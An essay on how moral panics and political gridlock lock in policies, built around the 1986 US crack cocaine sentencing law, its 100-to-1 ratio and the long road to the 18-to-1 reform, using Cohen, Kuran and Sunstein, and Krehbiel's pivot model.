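# How moral panics lock in technology policies, and how to forecast which AI safety measures will stay

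## What a moral panic is and what it means for a policy to be locked in

A moral panic is a burst of public alarm about a person, group or practice that observers judge to be out of proportion to the harm. Sociologists introduced the term in the early 1970s, and it is now common in political argument, usually as an accusation. Moral panics matter for technology policy because legislators tend to act while the alarm lasts. Drug penalties, controls on encryption (scrambling messages so that outsiders cannot read them), internet decency laws, restrictions on video games and age limits on social media all came out of periods of public or official worry, and governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence in another such period. Some rules of this kind disappear within a few years, while others stay in force for decades, long after the public has moved on and sometimes after researchers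 have shown that the original fear was mistaken.

Explaining the difference requires two bodies of research that are rarely combined, sociological work on public alarm and work in economics and political science on why early choices persist.

### Cohen's account and the five tests

The founding study of moral panics is the sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined the reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers, in 1960s England. The reaction followed a sequence. A group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it as a stereotype, a "folk devil". Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The authorities devise new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Then the problem fades, or gets worse and becomes more visible.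 In *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), a review of the field, Critcher stresses that Cohen did not think the sequence inevitable, since events can interrupt or divert it.

Parliament strengthened a drugs bill it was already considering and passed a new measure on criminal damage as a direct response to the Mods and Rockers. Cohen thought these measures were as much ritual as remedy. Cohen's definition covers both panics that survive only in folklore and panics that change law and social policy, but it gives no way to predict which kind a panic will be.

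*Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda 2009, first published in 1994) defines a moral panic by five criteria: heightened concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, considerable consensus that the threat is real, disproportion between the concern and the harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and subsides quickly.

The American alarm over missing children, which Critcher recounts from a study by the sociologist Joel Best, illustrates the tests. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida, and his parents became prominent campaigners. Polls in the mid-1980s found widespread concern about child safety. Hostility focused on the psychopathic stranger. The consensus included doctors, officials, feminists and the New Right. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year, but from 1985 journalists attacked the inflated claims and attention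 declined. By then Congress had set up a national system for recording missing persons (1982) and a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (1984), which still operates.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda call the new laws, agencies or professions that a panic leaves behind its institutional legacy. They distinguish this from a change in what people consider acceptable, which can happen without a new law. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, makes the stronger claim that panics that each look short-lived can together create systems of regulation and control that long outlast them. He cites the political scientist James Morone, who argued that outcries over alcohol, the sex trade and drugs let the United States build enforcement powers that Americans' suspicion of big government would otherwise have prevented.

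### When the feared thing is a technology

*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to the emergence or use of media or technologies, especially by young people. Thierer takes three characteristics from the media scholar Alice Marwick: technopanics focus on a new medium, treat young people's use of it as a sickness, and end in attempts to control either young people or the companies that supply the medium.

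People in a technopanic usually argue that something frightening will happen unless we regulate, so we must regulate. Thierer disputes the claim that it will happen without regulation. The evidence may be thin, other causes may be at work, people respond differently to the same film or game, and milder remedies may exist. These are sensible checks on any fear. But Thierer, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, is arguing against precautionary regulation of information technology in general. The word "technopanic" already implies that conclusion, so anyone who adopts it concedes much of his case.

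The psychologist Amy Orben is more interested in why the same alarm keeps returning. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. The following year a paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Very similar claims followed about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

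1. *Panic creation.* A technology spreads, and people connect it with some worrying trend, such as youth crime or depression. They tend to assume that technology shapes society and that society can do little in return.
2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians gain by standing up for children against an industry, and they hand the search for an answer to scientists.
3. *Wheel reinvention.* Researchers start on the new technology almost from nothing.
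4. *No progress, then a new panic.* The evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, another technology draws the attention away, and the cycle restarts.

The third stage is surprising because television studies would be expected to help researchers study video games. Orben's explanation is that the field grew out of practical worries and has no shared theory to connect them. Researchers first treat the technology as a single thing and children as a single group, and test whether one harms the other. Later they separate ages and kinds of content, and recognise that influence runs both ways, since an unhappy child may turn to the screen. Around then a new device arrives. Funding and prestige move to it, and researchers leave the old findings behind because they have no theory of how those findings would apply to it.

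Orben draws on David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". A legislature must therefore either act before the research is done or wait until the technology is entrenched. Orben also notes that pressure to regulate a technology drops once a new one replaces it in the headlines. This seems to imply that pressure to re-examine the rules already passed drops as well, though Orben does not pursue the point.

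It is harder to say how often alarms follow this pattern. Orben argues from historical examples, nearly all about children and media, and gives no count. Such examples are also subject to selection bias. People remember the radio scare as a panic because radio turned out to be harmless, but nobody now calls the early warnings about cigarettes a panic.

### The quarrel over proportion

Disproportion is the most important of the five tests and the hardest to apply. Calling a reaction excessive requires a measure of the real harm and an agreed scale for comparing the reaction with it. Garland points out that what must be measured usually includes not only the number of incidents but also the size of a potential threat and a sense of moral danger, which can't be counted the way muggings can. Some critics go further and say that analysts merely compare the public's picture of the world with their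 own. Garland takes a middle position, that the facts can be known but people will continue to differ in their moral judgements about them.

People can also use the label to dismiss fears that are justified. Garland describes how criminologists in the 1970s used it to dismiss evidence of rising crime, until a group that included Jock Young, one of the first writers to use the phrase, insisted on taking crime seriously. The historian Philip Jenkins set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet, but after looking at the material he concluded that the problem was real and neglected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading scholars of moral panics declined to use the term for the reaction, although it appeared to meet most of the criteria. Garland suspects that they thought the term fit but found it ethically impossible to use. If so, whether an episode gets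 called a moral panic depends partly on the sympathies of the person describing it.

In the introduction to the 2002 edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen says that the term does not imply that the thing feared is unreal. Calling the fear exaggerated can mean that the thing is less serious than people say, or less serious than other problems that get less attention. Cohen later considered the idea of "good" moral panics, for example over state atrocities, which usually get too little reaction. Specialists still disagreed about what the term covers forty years after the book first appeared. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, reports that Critcher would regard a good moral panic as a contradiction in terms.

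The measurement objection has a decent reply, however. Goode (2008), one of the two sociologists behind the five tests, argues in *Moral panics and disproportionality* that some of the claims behind an alarm can be checked. His example is the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s, which critics had called a reasonable response to a real danger. In 1967 *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news swept the country. A detailed refutation appeared in 1971 and attracted far less notice. The press also falsely reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind.

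This seems right for specific factual claims, but it is less useful for the vaguer fear that LSD would turn the young against work and convention. The test also comes late. Congress put LSD in the most restrictive legal category in 1970, a year before the refutation. Goode does offer clues that are visible at the time, including rare outcomes presented as typical, words like "plague" and "epidemic", and bills that suspend constitutional guarantees. Real emergencies produce the same signs, so these clues are only a reason to check. Much of the alarm about AI concerns events that have not happened, so the after-the-fact test cannot yet be applied to it.

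### Why early choices stick

A mistaken alarm can do lasting damage because legislators often keep the rule after the mistake comes to light. The usual explanation is path dependence, a process in which early choices make switching harder later. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s for competing technologies. If each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, a small, even accidental early lead can grow until a rival cannot catch up, even if the rival would have served everyone better.

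Arthur identified four sources of these increasing returns, and the political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that they operate in politics too. For example, when a law makes websites check their visitors' ages, firms buy checking systems and don't want to pay set-up costs again for a different system. Regulators and staff become skilled at this kind of check and don't learn about the alternatives. Banks, phone makers and schools fit their own procedures to it, so changing the law means coordinating changes in all of them. Finally, people expect the law to stay, so they don't invest in a replacement, which helps keep the law in place.

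A hypothetical example shows how quickly switching rules can stop being worthwhile. Suppose rule A would produce benefits of 10 units a year and rule B would produce 13, and each costs 6 to set up. B is the better choice at the start, but legislators in a hurry pick A. Switching later means paying 6 to set up B, plus 4 for every year A has been in force, to retrain staff and change everything built around A. After *t* years, switching therefore costs 6 + 4*t*. The gain is 3 a year, or 30 for a government that looks ten years ahead and 12 for one that looks four years ahead.

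| Years rule A has been in force | Cost of switching to B | Net gain, looking ten years ahead | Net gain, looking four years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | −18 |
| 9 | 42 | −12 | −30 |

Rule B is better throughout. The far-sighted government has six years to change course, while the one that looks ahead about one electoral term has a year and a half.

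The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that staying with A after year six is not obviously a mistake, because by then it really is cheaper than switching. And if B were worth the trouble earlier, someone could make money by organising the switch. This is a strong point about markets, but Pierson answered that politics mostly lacks people with that incentive. No investor profits from replacing a bad statute, politicians care less about benefits that arrive after the next election, and constitutions are designed to make laws hard to change. The model gives only the shape of the curve, so the size of the switching costs for any actual law has to be determined empirically.

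### Persistence and lock-in

A policy persists if it stays in force, for good reasons or bad. Lock-in is the narrower case in which a policy persists even though today's decision-makers would not adopt it if it were new, or the evidence shows that it does not work.

| | Stays in force | Goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | Justified persistence | Loss of an effective rule |
| **Does not work** | Lock-in | Correction |

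The table covers only the evidence half of the definition. Rule A in its ninth year does some good, so it "works", but it counts as locked in under the other half because nobody starting from scratch would choose it over B. Many rules cannot be placed in either row with any confidence because nobody has measured their effects.

Garland warns that a rule which began in a panic and still exists is not necessarily locked in. Child abuse set off exaggerated scares, including a wholly imaginary one about satanic rituals, and led to a large system of supervision that remained afterward. But ordinary abuse is real and common, and once people could see it they would have demanded controls even without the hysteria. A lasting rule can come from a justified alarm or from an exaggerated alarm about a real problem.

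A law passed in response to an imaginary threat is not necessarily locked in, even if it survives. Congress passed the Mann Act in 1910, amid newspaper stories of Asian conspirators who kidnapped young white women into prostitution. Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that no one found a single such case during the scare, and note that the law remains on the books. But Congress has since rewritten it, and prosecutors now use it against people who take minors across state lines for sex, so a legislature starting afresh would probably want something like it.

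Rules that work can also be repealed. In 1976 Congress stopped threatening to withhold highway money from states that did not require motorcyclists to wear helmets. Riders' groups had lobbied hard against the requirement. Over the next few years, about half the states repealed or weakened their helmet laws, and deaths among riders rose.

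## How public alarm became law in the 1986 crack cocaine penalties

A rule can outlast public alarm only if a legislature passes it before the alarm fades. The US Congress acted unusually fast in 1986, setting prison terms for crack cocaine, a cheap smokable form of the drug, four months after a young basketball player died. Theories of how beliefs spread, how attention fades and how ready-made solutions get applied to new problems each explain part of what happened.

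### How a fear spreads

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that this habit can reinforce itself once people take their cues from one another. Talking about a striking event makes similar events easier to recall, so the risk seems larger and people talk about it more.

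Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Some people join in because they know little about the risk and reasonably assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or express a worry they don't feel, to keep other people's approval. Activists, officials and companies can also start a cascade on purpose by publicising well-chosen cases.

The cascade stops when nobody gains by changing what they say in public. The belief and the policy built on it can then survive even if scientists discredit the original evidence. Doubters keep quiet because speaking up would make them unpopular, and one person has little chance of changing the debate. Younger people learn the accepted view. The article's main example is Love Canal, a chemical waste site near Niagara Falls. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, it was still a symbol of corporate poisoning two decades after scientists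 had found the health fears essentially unfounded.

Economists have reproduced the informational half of this process in laboratory experiments. The claim about lasting policies has weaker support, because Kuran and Sunstein base it on a few cases they regard as overreactions. They accept that cascades can also do good by drawing attention to neglected dangers. The theory also allows for sudden reversals, because a small shock can bring widely hidden doubts into the open. It can therefore explain both a policy that lasts and one that collapses, which limits its use for forecasting.

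### Attention and ready-made solutions

The economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 that public attention to a domestic problem passes through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, few people notice the problem. Then the public becomes alarmed about it and enthusiastic about solving it. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would require, and in the fourth, their interest declines. Finally, the issue fades into the background, though it usually still gets more attention than it did before the alarm. Downs based the cycle on his impressions of the environmental movement.

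Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In almost every policy area, such changes had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but in the areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak decade, it averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards.

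The federal government was growing in those years anyway, so the burst of concern may not have caused all of the difference. But the finding fits Downs's last stage. Later activity also mostly reworked what already existed. In commerce, for example, the share of changes that replaced one organisation with another rose from 38 per cent in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

Neither theory predicts which law a worried legislature will pass, a question the political scientist John Kingdon took up in 1984. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his account, problems, policy proposals and politics run as separate streams, and occasionally a policy window opens in which someone can join them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the proposal usually has to exist beforehand because attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. Most windows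 therefore close unused. Kingdon writes, in a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The resulting law may depend more on the proposals they had ready than on the problem that alarmed the public.

### From Len Bias to the signing

In 1986 Congress had a ready solution in the mandatory minimum, the shortest prison term a judge may impose. It had adopted minimums for drug offences in the 1950s and repealed nearly all of them in 1970, after a Senate committee observed that lengthening sentences had not reduced drug crime. The *1995 Report to the Congress* (1995) by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, traces their return to 1984, two years before the alarm over crack peaked.

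Len Bias, a University of Maryland basketball star, died of cocaine intoxication in June 1986, days after the Boston Celtics chose him second in the professional draft. An assistant medical examiner said Bias had probably been smoking cocaine. The state's chief medical examiner said residue in the nasal passages suggested snorting, and a toxicologist thought the cocaine found at the scene was probably not crack. Newspapers across the country reported the assistant examiner's account. At a Senate hearing on crack on 15 July, speakers cited Bias eleven times. A year later, a teammate who had been present testified that they had all snorted powder, but the press paid little attention, as it had with the refutation of the LSD chromosome scare.

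In July 1986, television carried 74 evening news segments on crack, and the national press published more than 1,000 stories in the months before the November elections. One report called crack "America's drug of choice" before anyone had measured how many people used it. Federal researchers later found that 95 per cent of cocaine users still preferred to snort powder.

Politicians also had electoral reasons to hurry. Eric Sterling, who had been the House Judiciary Committee lawyer mainly responsible for the penalties, testified in *Cocaine Sentencing Policy* (Sterling, 2007) that the House Democratic leadership conceived the bill as a way to improve the party's chances in November. By then Sterling ran a foundation that campaigned for reform, so he is not a neutral witness, but he was criticising a law he had helped to write. He also recalled how a reputation for softness could hurt a politician.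 In 1978 Gerald Solomon unseated Congressman Edward Pattison, who had admitted trying marijuana, after regularly calling him "Pot-tison".

Work on the penalties began in August. A House subcommittee asked its staff to consult drug agents and prosecutors about what quantities would mark a high-level trafficker, then set thresholds without holding hearings. Its bill treated one gram of crack like 50 grams of powder. The full House took up the drug bill on 11 September and made it harsher on the floor. According to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the House voted 359 to 52 to let the armed forces help with drug searches and arrests outside the country's land area and 296 to 112 to add a death penalty, then passed the bill 392 to 16.

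Within a week, President Reagan sent Congress his own bill, according to files at the Reagan Library (1986). Bob Dole, the Republican leader, introduced it in the Senate with a ratio of 20 to 1. The Senate's main bill had a ratio of 100 to 1, which became law.

| | Five-year minimum | Ten-year minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee bill | 20 g of crack or 1,000 g of powder | 100 g of crack or 5,000 g of powder | 50 to 1 |
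| Act as passed | 5 g of crack or 500 g of powder | 50 g of crack or 5,000 g of powder | 100 to 1 |

The powder-to-crack ratio doubled, but the amount of crack that brought a five-year sentence fell to a quarter of the subcommittee's figure. The minimums were meant for "major" and "serious" traffickers, and the Senate Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, said the ten-year term was for "kingpins". *Take another crack at that cocaine law* (Sterling, 2006) compared the ten-year quantities to a briefcase of powder and a candy bar of crack. Senator Lawton Chiles justified the lower thresholds by crack's "especially lethal characteristics". Beyond such statements, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found no discussion of the ratio in the legislative history and no single consistent reason for it.

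Senators complained about the pace. The Congressional Record (1986) for 26 September shows Dole apologising for a "last-minute rush" and planning to break off the drug debate in the early afternoon so the Senate could turn to tax reform. Senator Charles Mathias objected that the package "did not emerge from the crucible of the committee process". Members also had access to doubts about the alarm itself. GovInfo's index *Anti Drug Abuse Act* lists an article, "Crack as a Scapegoat", among the material members placed in the Record that day.

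Kuran and Sunstein name committees, a second chamber and the president's veto as protections against cascades. In 1986 Congress largely bypassed the committees, the Senate doubled the House's ratio, and the president wanted a drug law too. The Senate did act as a check on the bill's death penalty provision, replacing it with mandatory life imprisonment after opponents threatened to block the bill (NZPA-Reuter, *Anti-drug bill approved*, 1986), but the ratio faced no comparable threat.

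The final bill also showed signs of haste. White House lawyers noticed that its definition of a "controlled substance analog", a chemical imitation of a banned drug, lacked an "or" between the second and third parts. They drafted a statement, also held at the Reagan Library, saying that Reagan was signing on the understanding that Congress had meant to include the word. He signed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act on 27 October.

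### What Congress knew and what it assumed

Congress knew that crack was a cheap, smokable form of cocaine and that its use was spreading. Members assumed that it was far more addictive than powder cocaine, caused more crime, psychosis and death, and appealed especially to the young. Crack was so new that hardly any research existed to test these beliefs.

In 1995, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that the form of cocaine matters mainly because it determines how people take it. Smoked cocaine takes effect within one to four minutes and wears off in about 30, while snorted powder takes 20 to 40 minutes and lasts about an hour. A faster, shorter and more intense effect makes dependence more likely. But injected powder acts about as strongly as smoked crack. So crack always comes in a highly addictive form, while powder's addictiveness depends on how the user takes it.

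The evidence on deaths was poor. Injection accounted for 12.7 per cent of cocaine-related deaths and smoking for 4.3 per cent, but the route was unknown in 70 per cent of cases. Smoking accounted for far more emergency room cases than injection. Researchers found little difference between the crimes people commit under the influence of crack and those they commit under the influence of powder cocaine.

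Violence was the strongest ground for treating crack differently. Researchers who testified to the Commission agreed that rival sellers were fighting over a new illegal market, often on street corners and in crack houses, where bystanders and customers were also at risk. Among people sentenced in federal courts in 1993, 27.9 per cent of crack offenders possessed dangerous weapons, compared with 15.1 per cent of powder cocaine offenders. Sterling, who opposed the penalties, conceded that crack had worsened existing problems in poor neighbourhoods, and he described residents protesting that they wanted their streets cleaned up. Their complaint is evidence that the harm was real and that newspapers and politicians did not invent the whole alarm.

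This doesn't show that the 100-to-1 ratio was reasonable. Weapons were less than twice as common with crack as with powder, and Sterling attributed the violence to the newness of the market, a temporary condition, rather than to the drug itself. He thought that residents needed more local policing and that federal agents should pursue international suppliers. The thresholds worked against that division, because sellers usually make crack from powder close to where they sell it. A supplier with 499 grams of powder fell below the five-year threshold, while a street dealer with five grams of crack made from that powder met it.

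In 2002 the U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that nobody could precisely measure the difference in addictiveness, but that it did not appear to justify the ratio. In Garland's terms, the alarm over crack exaggerated a real problem. Congress was right that crack posed some greater dangers, but it had no evidence for the size of the difference it wrote into law.

### What the peak of alarm left in the statute

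Interest in drugs continued after the signing. According to the Congressional Research Service (1988), Congress worked on drug budgets and oversight of the new law in 1987, then on another large drug bill in 1988. Members added a five-year minimum sentence to that bill for simple possession of more than five grams of crack. They did so on the floor, with little debate and against the Justice Department's advice. This roughly fits Peters and Hogwood's figures, since the second round of activity built on the first.

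Four features of the 1986 law made it harder to correct later. Research supports the general point that government activity stays higher after concern peaks. The claim that alarm tends to produce these particular features is a generalisation from examples, including this law.

The most important feature of the law was its use of fixed numbers. Because the gram thresholds were in the statute, only Congress could change them, whatever later evidence showed. In 1984, by contrast, Congress had left detailed sentences to the Sentencing Commission. The commission then built its drug guidelines around the 1986 thresholds and applied the 100-to-1 ratio at every level, including quantities too small to trigger a mandatory minimum. Changing the penalties in response to later evidence therefore meant changing both the statute and the guidelines modelled on it.

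The law also set no expiry date for the penalties and did not require Congress to review them once better data existed. Congress did not order a report on the different penalties for crack and powder cocaine until 1994, eight years after setting the ratio. A review clause would have forced members to look at the evidence on a known date, though it would not have guaranteed a change.

We can't tell from the vote of 392 to 16 alone whether members really agreed or had the silent doubts that Kuran and Sunstein describe. Either way, almost every member who stayed in Congress would have to disown an earlier vote to support a change.

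Finally, the law was directed against a named enemy, drugs. *Irrational Intolerance*, an essay on the drug historians' blog Points, quotes Reagan speaking of the "evil of drugs" at the signing. Sterling said that for twenty years the fear of looking "soft on drugs" had held back attempts to change the cocaine sentences. In Congress, even a proposal to raise the amount of crack that triggered a mandatory sentence could be attacked as tolerating crack dealing.

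## Why a later majority rarely restores the old rule

In 1995 the Sentencing Commission unanimously advised Congress to reduce the 100-to-1 ratio. Congress cut it to 18 to 1 fifteen years later, and that is still the law in December 2026. Even after an alarm has passed and a calmer majority is in office, a simple majority in the United States is often too small to change a law. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel modeled what happens in that situation.

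### Pivots and the gridlock interval

Krehbiel (1998), in *Pivotal Politics*, argued that a bill's fate usually depends on the vote that ends a filibuster or overrides a president's veto, rather than the vote that gives the bill a majority. Ending a filibuster, in which senators refuse to let a debate close, takes 60 of the 100 senators, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Krehbiel concluded that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that the bills that do pass usually have large, bipartisan majorities.

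The model places legislators on a line, for example from lenient to harsh. Each votes for whichever option is closer to their preferred policy. According to lecture slides from the University of Georgia, the median legislator, who has half the others on each side, first proposes a bill. Senators may then filibuster it, the president may veto it, and Congress may override the veto. If the bill fails, the existing policy stays.

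If senators are ranked from most lenient to harshest, a bill that loosens a law gains votes from the lenient end first, so it needs the 60th senator to get past a filibuster. A bill that tightens a law gains votes from the harsh end first and needs the 41st. These two senators are the pivots. If the president would veto a looser law, its supporters need the 67th senator.

No bill can replace a policy that lies between the pivots, because any change would move the policy away from one pivot, who would block it. The range between the pivots is called the gridlock interval.

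### What a passing alarm leaves behind

Suppose positions on drug sentences run from 0 (lenient) to 100 (harsh). The median legislator is at 50, the pivots are at 40 and 60, and the policy is at 45. (These are positions on the scale, not numbers of senators.) The median legislator would like to move the policy to 50, but the pivot at 40 prefers 45 to anything harsher, so the policy stays at 45.

Then an alarm shifts everyone 15 points towards harshness, which puts the median at 65 and the pivots at 55 and 75. The median legislator proposes a policy of 65. The pivot at 55 is ten points from both the old policy and the proposed one, so that legislator has no reason to block the change, and the policy moves to 65.

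When the alarm passes, everyone returns to their original position and the median legislator wants 50 again. But the harsh pivot, back at 60, is only five points from the policy of 65, so it will reject anything below 55. The policy moves to 55, inside the gridlock interval, and stays there. The law is now ten points harsher than before the alarm, although every legislator holds the same views as then.

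A bigger alarm can have a smaller lasting effect. If every legislator's views shift by 40 points, the policy moves to 90. When views return to normal, the pivot at 60 is 30 points from the policy and would accept any policy between 30 and 90, so the median legislator can move it back to 50.

| Size of the shift | Policy at the height of the alarm | Policy after views return | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
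| 5 | 45 | 45 | none |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 10 harsher |
| 12.5 | 60 | 60 | 15 harsher |
| 15 | 65 | 55 | 10 harsher |
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 5 harsher |
| 40 | 90 | 50 | 5 harsher |

The worst case is a shift of 12.5, which takes the policy exactly to the edge of the normal gridlock interval, where nobody can correct it. A larger shift takes the policy outside the interval, and the further out it lands, the more of the excess the harsh pivot is willing to undo. A moderate excess can therefore leave a larger lasting change than an extreme one. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar point about the model in general, that moderate policies are hard to move and policies that do move often move a long way.

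Once an alarm has moved the policy away from 45, it never returns there. The majority had accepted 45 only because the lenient pivot blocked anything harsher, so even a majority that gets everything it wants will set the policy at 50.

The result depends on everyone returning fully to their old views. If the harsh pivot keeps five points of the alarm and settles at 65, a policy of 65 stays in place, while a policy of 90 still falls to 50. Political scientists who have tested the model on American laws since the Second World War found that both kinds of pivot help explain which ones passed, though the filibuster explains little before the 1970s.

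### Agendas, attention and blame

In the model, the median legislator's bill always gets a vote, but in Congress a bill with enough supporters can still fail. Committee chairs and the Senate majority leader decide which bills reach the floor, and there is time for only a few. Senators can also block a bill for reasons unrelated to its content. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* points out that they sometimes filibuster the majority's bills until they get votes on their own priorities.

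In the model, correction also comes as soon as views return to normal. In practice, the public has usually lost interest in the subject by then, and legislators gain little by spending time on it.

Perhaps the most important omission is blame. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the decision to someone else, or support a position once it becomes popular.

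Loosening a rule is politically riskier than tightening it, because a crime by a released prisoner can become an election issue, while a prisoner held years longer than necessary rarely does. In 1986 William Horton, who was serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts, failed to return from a weekend release, and the following year he raped a woman in Maryland. Supporters of George H. W. Bush used the case in television advertising against the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, in the 1988 presidential election, although an earlier governor had started the release programme.

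To add blame to the worked example, suppose a vote to loosen the law feels to every legislator like eight extra points of distance, while a vote to tighten it adds none. With the policy at 65, the harsh pivot is five points away. Even a bill that landed exactly on 60 would feel eight points away, so this legislator blocks every bill and the policy stays at 65 instead of falling to 55. A policy of 90 still drops to 50, which would feel 18 points away instead of 30. The figure of eight is arbitrary, but any such penalty makes moderate excess harder to remove.

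### The rejection of 1995

These are the main attempts to change the amount of cocaine that triggers the five-year minimum sentence:

| | Crack | Powder | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 Act | 5 g | 500 g | 100 to 1 | Law until 2010 |
| Sentencing Commission, 1997 | 25 to 75 g | 125 to 375 g | 5 to 1 at either end of the ranges | No law |
| Fair Sentencing Act, 2010 | 28 g | 500 g | 18 to 1 | Law |
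| EQUAL Act, 2021 | 500 g | 500 g | 1 to 1 | Passed the House, no Senate vote |

The table omits the Commission's 1995 proposal because it concerned the sentencing guidelines, not the statutory minimums. The Commission voted 4 to 3 to propose guidelines that treated crack and powder cocaine equally and added time for violence and other harms. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Special Report to the Congress* (1997) records that the dissenters doubted these additions could fully reflect the greater harm done by crack.

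This time the rules favoured reform. A guideline change takes effect automatically on 1 November unless Congress passes a law to stop it, so sentences would have fallen if Congress had done nothing. Forty-one senators could have saved the proposal with a filibuster, and a president could have saved it with a veto backed by more than a third of either chamber.

Nobody used these powers. The Senate took up the rejection by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Record (1995), and the House passed it by 332 to 83. Representative Bobby Scott said in the House debate that Congress had never before rejected a Commission recommendation, despite some 500 opportunities. President Clinton signed the bill on 30 October.

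Krehbiel's pivots cannot explain this outcome, because the majority voted for the harsher sentences. But it isn't clear that the majority believed in them. Deborah Pryce, who opened the debate in favour of the rejection, noted that the House Judiciary Committee did not think 100 to 1 was the right ratio. In *Statement on Signing Legislation Rejecting U.S. Sentencing Commission Recommendations*, Clinton (1995), a year away from an election, conceded that "some adjustment is warranted", but said he would not let drug dealers "get the idea that the cost of doing business is going down". These statements fit Weaver's theory well, but people who sincerely wanted a smaller change would also say the same things.

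There were also real objections to the proposal. The Commission could not change the statutory minimum, so five grams of crack would still have brought five years in prison, while 4.9 grams could have brought six months or less. Pryce used this example to argue against the proposal. The fixed thresholds of the 1986 law thus became a reason to reject a partial repair.

Members also disagreed about how to close the gap. Bart Stupak, a Democrat and former police officer, wanted to raise the penalties for powder cocaine. So did Bernie Sanders, although he voted against the rejection. Krehbiel's single line from lenient to harsh can't represent this disagreement, because two legislators who both want equal penalties may be at opposite ends of it.

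Neither objection fully explains another vote that evening. John Conyers offered a substitute bill that, by his account, changed the penalties only for possessing crack, not for dealing it. It lost 98 to 316. Bill McCollum, who led the case for the rejection, replied that five grams was 20 to 50 doses and that anyone holding that much was a dealer.

Congress asked the Commission to try again, but specified in Public Law 104-38 that crack sentences should generally remain longer than powder sentences, which ruled out equal treatment. The House also voted down a deadline of March 1996 for the new proposals. McCollum called the deadline unnecessary because the Commission would report that May anyway, but the Commission did not report until April 1997.

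### From 100 to 1 to 18 to 1

In the 1997 report, the Commission unanimously agreed that it could not justify the 100-to-1 ratio, and it warned that courts would sentence hundreds more people each month under the existing law. Its vice chairman, Michael Gelacak, added that a national survey had found that people generally chose shorter sentences for crack traffickers than the guidelines required. He acknowledged that opponents could call lower penalties "soft on crime", and Congress did not change the law.

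Support for change then came from conservatives. In 2001 the Republican senators Jeff Sessions and Orrin Hatch introduced a bill that would have set a ratio of 20 to 1, but it did not become law. According to testimony by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, Hatch and the Democrat Patrick Leahy also asked for another study, which led to the 2002 report that again found the existing ratio unjustified.

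This delay is hard to explain with the model. A policy that senior members of both parties think is excessive probably lies outside the gridlock interval, so it should change as soon as someone proposes a bill. Instead, the change took another eight years. Fading attention and crowded agendas are more likely explanations than a shortage of votes, although Congress held no vote that would settle the question.

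In 2007 the Commission modestly lowered the guideline sentences for crack and applied the change to people already in prison, which led judges to shorten more than 16,000 sentences. Like the larger cut proposed in 1995, this one would take effect unless Congress objected. Congress had blocked the 1995 proposal but let the 2007 change through. The model would predict this, since a majority that wants harsh sentences has less reason to overturn a small cut than a large one.

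In 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act set the ratio at 18 to 1 and abolished the five-year minimum for simple possession that Congress had added in 1988. Its author, the Democratic senator Richard Durbin, later said on the Senate Judiciary Committee website that his original bill would have eliminated the disparity, and he called the final version a compromise. Democrats and their allies then held 59 Senate seats, one short of the number needed to end a filibuster.

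The 2010 Act fits Krehbiel's model better than any other episode. The majority wanted equality, but a minority could block it, and the law stopped partway and has stayed there for sixteen years.

Even so, the model doesn't quite fit the details. It predicts that the majority will choose a law the pivotal senator finds barely better than the old one. If that law was 18 to 1, the senator's ideal ratio must have been 59 to 1, halfway between 18 and 100. Yet Sessions had proposed 20 to 1 in 2001, the same ratio as in Reagan's 1986 bill. The senators who could block the bill seem to have gotten roughly the ratio they wanted instead of the worst one they would tolerate. Blocking power may therefore preserve more of an old policy than the model predicts.

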